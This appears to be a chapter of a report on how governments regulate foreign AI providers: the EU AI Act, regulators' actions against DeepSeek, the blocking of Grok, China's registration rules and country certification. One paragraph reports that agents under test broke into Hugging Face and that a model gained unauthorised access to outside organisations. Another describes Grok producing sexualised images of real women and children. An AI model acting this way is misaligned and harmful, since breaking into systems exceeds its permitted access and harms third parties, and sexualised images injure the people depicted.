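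The 40-bit encryption rule is the closer parallel. Companies with revenue at stake obeyed it, and it weakened the products they sold to Americans. Anthropic likewise quickly obeyed the June order, which took a tool away from the Americans it was supposed to protect, including people who used Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Their complaint applies to any hosted model, since the developer's home government is best placed to order a shutdown. If the Chinese developer in the worked example hosted its model instead of publishing the weights, its German users would depend on the Chinese government in the same way.

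## Rules where the users are: the European Union and national blocking orders

The June order worked because it came from Anthropic's own government. Most governments have no leading AI developer to give orders to, but all have users. They can set conditions for serving those users and tell app stores and internet providers to cut off a company that ignores the conditions. The European Union has relied mainly on conditions, while Indonesia and Malaysia have used blocks.

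### When the AI Act applies to a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. A developer can place a model on the market by selling access over the internet or offering the weights for download, so the Act can apply to a developer with no server, office or employee in Europe.

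A separate provision concerns AI systems, the products that companies build on models. It covers a foreign company if somebody uses the system's output in the EU. For example, if a German bank pays an Indian firm to rank job applicants and the firm does this with AI, the Act can apply to the Indian firm even though it sells no AI in Europe. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that this could be an open-ended risk for foreign providers, because the line between intended and incidental use in the EU is still unclear.

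The Act also gives the EU some say over how models offered in Europe were trained. Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble extends this requirement to training that took place outside the EU, for example in a Malaysian data centre.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is not capable enough to belong there. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group.

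| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-weight model without systemic risk, under a free licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

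DeepSeek's V3, one of the world's best-known open-weight models, probably falls below the threshold and so could have avoided the strictest duties. Its main training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. The Commission depends on developers to report their own compute. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups urged the EU in a November 2026 open letter to build the capacity to check such claims.

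The authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU that a foreign provider appoints in writing. It keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers officials' questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This gives officials someone to contact, which Brazil lacked after X closed its local office. But the fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so a Chinese developer's representative in Vienna does not give the Commission any of the developer's assets to seize.

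### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer to an information request alone.

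Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so it benefits when they take the rules seriously. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they gave outside testers. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, focusing on those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

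A harder legal problem arose that summer, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more details, including where the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

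Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Act also depends on a model being sold to users, which makes it awkward to apply to harm the model does before it has any. To argue that the Act applies, the Commission can point to its own 2025 guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its first large training run and developers are expected to manage systemic risks from then on. No court has settled the question.

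The office is also small. Its AI safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases", but by late November its only known steps against OpenAI and Anthropic were requests for information.

Most big American developers have cooperated. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives providers a simpler way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese company. Developers can comply with the Act without signing, but the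 lack of Chinese signatories left the Commission with less information about Chinese models than about American ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin and many paying customers in Europe, so the Commission could collect a fine from them or threaten their sales. It has no such leverage over a Chinese developer without European assets.

### Do European rules become global rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that has to change its product for Europe may find it cheapest to sell the changed product everywhere, so a European rule spreads without a treaty. Bradford named five conditions for this, and AI meets some of them better than others:

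- **A large market.** The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy people. American developers want their business, but a company that earns its money elsewhere can do without it.
- **The capacity to enforce.** The AI Office has wide powers but few technical staff.
- **Strict rules.** On general-purpose models the EU is stricter than its peers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that no other jurisdiction in their sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China. It also shows that few governments had copied this part of the Act.
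- **A target that cannot move away.** Investors can take their money to a country with looser rules, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The AI Act does well here, because a developer gains nothing by moving its servers.
- **A product that is hard to divide.** A separate version for Europe has to be difficult or expensive to provide.

The last condition is the most disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI is easier to divide by market than data processing was. Companies rebuilt whole databases to comply with the GDPR, and running a second, laxer system would have cost extra. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. But Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. Adapting the model for each market would cost too much, so the code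 would become the global standard for companies that signed it.

Each argument holds for some of the duties. Everyone benefits if a developer makes its weights harder to steal, and people elsewhere can read a training summary published for Europeans. But a developer can hand over documents in one country and withhold them in another, and it can use geolocation to switch off a feature only in the EU.

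A company can also keep the whole product out of Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but did not release it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked about privacy. In 2024 Meta released versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they could still use products others had built on the model. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but the AI Act was not the only cause, since Meta's main dispute with regulators at the time was over using Europeans' posts as training data.

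When a company responds to a rule by withholding a product from Europe, the rule changes what Europeans can use but not how the company treats anyone else. Such gaps have often been temporary, as with Bard, because the companies ultimately wanted European customers. DeepSeek tested how such rules work on a company that seems to want those customers less.

### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, as DeepSeek's app was becoming popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

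The Garante found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. Since DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, the GDPR applied. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered both companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

The order was addressed only to DeepSeek and did not tell Italian internet providers to block the website. Users in Italy with accounts could keep using the service unless DeepSeek cut them off, and nobody in Italy could force it to do so. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but the companies had their registered address in Beijing.

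DeepSeek made some changes for Europe. In February it added a European section to its privacy policy. On 21 May the Greek data protection authority ordered it to name a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires, and DeepSeek did so within a week. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) concludes that regulators get faster results from narrow demands like this one, where anyone can see whether the company has complied.

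They also report that Italy's ban was still in force in January 2026. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* says instead that the service returned after DeepSeek made commitments on data protection. Whichever account is right, DeepSeek was soon negotiating with a second Italian regulator about how it treated Italian users.

In June 2025 AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, began investigating whether DeepSeek gave people enough warning that its answers might be false. AGCM had objected that the only warning was in English, even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek offered to translate its terms of use, and AGCM (2026) also describes permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the authority made these commitments binding and closed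 the case. DeepSeek had denied being in the Italian market but still accepted the Italian regulator's terms, perhaps because they were so easy to meet.

### Berlin's letter to Apple and Google

The Berlin data protection authority tried to act through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores, stop sending users' data to China or bring those transfers into line with the GDPR. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the authority reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

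Apple and Google are plausible gatekeepers for AI because they control the main way of installing apps on nearly every phone outside China, and both have a great deal to lose in Germany. Berlin reported DeepSeek to them under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify an online platform of illegal material. The platform must consider the notice but makes its own decision. Apple and Google left DeepSeek in their German stores, so users could still install it, and the notice seems to have changed little at DeepSeek.

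The legal argument was also open to doubt. Berlin's regulator said DeepSeek was breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring data out of the EU. Christakis thinks those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users, although other parts of the GDPR do. Apple and Google would have had to decide between the regulator's view and a specialist's, and they had little reason to remove a popular app on that basis without a binding order.

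### Why South Korea got more

South Korea's privacy regulator also contacted DeepSeek in January 2025. Within days DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account. It removed its app from Korean stores on 15 February at the regulator's request, but existing users kept access. Over the next two months it named a local representative, let users keep their questions out of its training data, introduced age checks and stopped sending the text of users' questions to a company owned by ByteDance. The app returned on 28 April.

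Christakis and Raj suggest that the Korean regulator's threats were more credible because it had already made a company destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country. Both explanations are guesses about a private company's motives, and the second is hard to reconcile with the size of the EU market as a whole.

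Italy's regulator banned DeepSeek two days after its first question, whereas South Korea's gave the company a list of things to fix and a way back into the app stores. Cooperation is still possible after a ban, but only if the company wants to return, as OpenAI did within weeks of a similar Italian ban in 2023.

DeepSeek could do without European users. Downloads of its models from Hugging Face grew by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, and Microsoft estimated its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. Its share stayed low in North America and most of Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to regulators, but people there also had ChatGPT and other good alternatives, so the effect of the bans is unclear.

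### Blocking Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. On 10 January, Indonesia's communications ministry became the first authority in the world to block Grok. Malaysia's regulator followed a day later. It had already sent notices to X and xAI, and found that their replies relied too heavily on users to report images after the harm had occurred.

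Local internet providers blocked Grok's own website but not X, which also had Grok built in. Users in both countries could reportedly still get answers from Grok on X, and a VPN gave access to the website. A more thorough block would have had to cut off all of X, as Brazil did in 2024.

X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It would also stop generating such pictures from scratch, but only in countries where they were illegal. Reporters soon found that the separate Grok app still produced some of this material. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

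The blocks were not the only pressure on X, because Britain's Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations in the same week. Still, X made concessions within days, while DeepSeek took months to make much smaller ones in Europe. X depended on advertisers and had large audiences in the countries that complained. It applied one of its two measures worldwide and the other country by country, which shows how easily an AI company can vary its product by location. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

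### The same model on someone else's server

Grok's best models were available only through xAI and its partners, so a change at xAI reached nearly all of the models' users. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so other companies could host the model. Microsoft began offering R1 on its cloud service on 29 January 2025, the day before Italy's order, and Amazon followed within a day. Microsoft did not allow its employees to use DeepSeek's app.

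Using R1 on Microsoft's servers did not defeat the purpose of the Italian order. The Garante was concerned about personal data, and Italians who used the model this way sent nothing to DeepSeek. India's technology minister also distinguished the model from DeepSeek's own service when he suggested hosting the company's models on Indian servers after security checks, even though the finance ministry had told its staff to avoid such tools. But if a government objects to what a model can produce, blocking the developer's app achieves very little, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can offer the same model under another name.

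Users may not know which model they are using. By September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones, according to a Stanford analysis that Christakis and Raj cite. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry about companies adopting open-source software without realising that it relies on Chinese AI.

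The AI Act partly deals with this by regulating the companies that build on a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and another company puts a product based on the model on the EU market, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. In the worked example, officials could fine a German business that sold a service built on the Chinese weights, inspect its records or order it to stop. They would find it much harder to act against a German who ran the model at home, and the Act exempts purely personal use in any case.

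### How China controls AI services

China's rules also depend on where the users are. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including services provided from abroad. They do not apply to research or to tools that a company uses only internally. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, needs a security assessment and must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

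A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering risks such as political subversion and discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The last requirement is meant to stop a provider from passing by refusing everything.

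The same standard closes much of the gap that open weights leave in an app ban. A company that builds a public service on someone else's model must use a registered model. A Shanghai start-up therefore cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot based on an unregistered version of Llama, even on its own servers. It can still download the weights and experiment with them.

If a foreign service ignores the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked by the national network filters, which long predate chatbots. App stores also comply. In August 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps similar to ChatGPT from its Chinese store. Apple had more reason to comply than it did in Berlin. Chinese law required the apps to have a licence, while the German authority had only sent a notice. Apple also made most of its iPhones in China.

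Chinese users lack American chatbots partly because of the filters and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve China, though some people get through with VPNs. Together, registration and filtering give Beijing much firmer control over what most of its public uses than any European government has. The drawback is that officials can also decide which political questions a chatbot may answer, and a democracy that copied the system would give its own officials the same power. The rules also do not govern what foreigners do with Chinese weights. If a Chinese developer makes its hosted chatbot avoid a forbidden subject, a company in Texas can still retrain the published version to discuss it.

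### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining control over markets with control over chips. Countries would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and set up an international organisation to audit how well each government enforced them. The organisation would certify countries, and national regulators would continue to license and inspect companies.

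Members would then write the penalties into their own laws. They would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from an uncertified country and could also stop exporting specialised chips to it. If Malaysia failed its audit, for example, its data centres could lose their supply of new chips, and German companies might be unable to import products that used models trained there. Each member would act at its own border and against its own companies, so none would have to enforce anything abroad.

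Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States separately stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator supervises them inadequately. The Financial Action Task Force also lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there.

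Auditing a few dozen regulators is easier than inspecting every developer in the world. The certificate would also give a government a reason to regulate companies it might otherwise leave alone because they mostly affect people abroad. But both the import ban and the chip ban have serious weaknesses.

Customs officers can easily identify an aircraft when it lands, but they cannot see whether a designer used an uncertified model to develop a car part. They also cannot check published weights, which cross borders without passing through customs. As AI becomes a routine tool in every industry, a strict import ban would cover almost all trade with an uncertified country, and a narrow one would miss most uses of AI. Members would also have to defend the ban under world trade law, which allows exceptions for security and public health but not for disguised protectionism.

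The chip ban is easier to enforce, but it depends on the few countries that control the supply. The United States already withholds Nvidia's chips without any international certificate, and it might be unwilling to let foreign auditors decide who receives them. Smaller countries could reasonably suspect that rich members would write the standards to suit their own companies. The threat of a ban weakens as Huawei makes more chips, or if Beijing prefers to go without American ones, as it did with the H200.

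The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move its riskiest projects into a defence ministry and keep its certificate. A larger difficulty is that the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, could do the most damage to the system by staying out. If members refused to trade with either country, they would hurt themselves badly, and if they made an exception, smaller countries would see little point in passing the audit.

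The US government opposes international regulation of AI, as Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, acknowledged in autumn 2026. The EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Monitoring is a much smaller commitment than a trade ban, but it could help show whether auditors can judge a country's oversight of AI well enough for other countries to base trade decisions on their findings.
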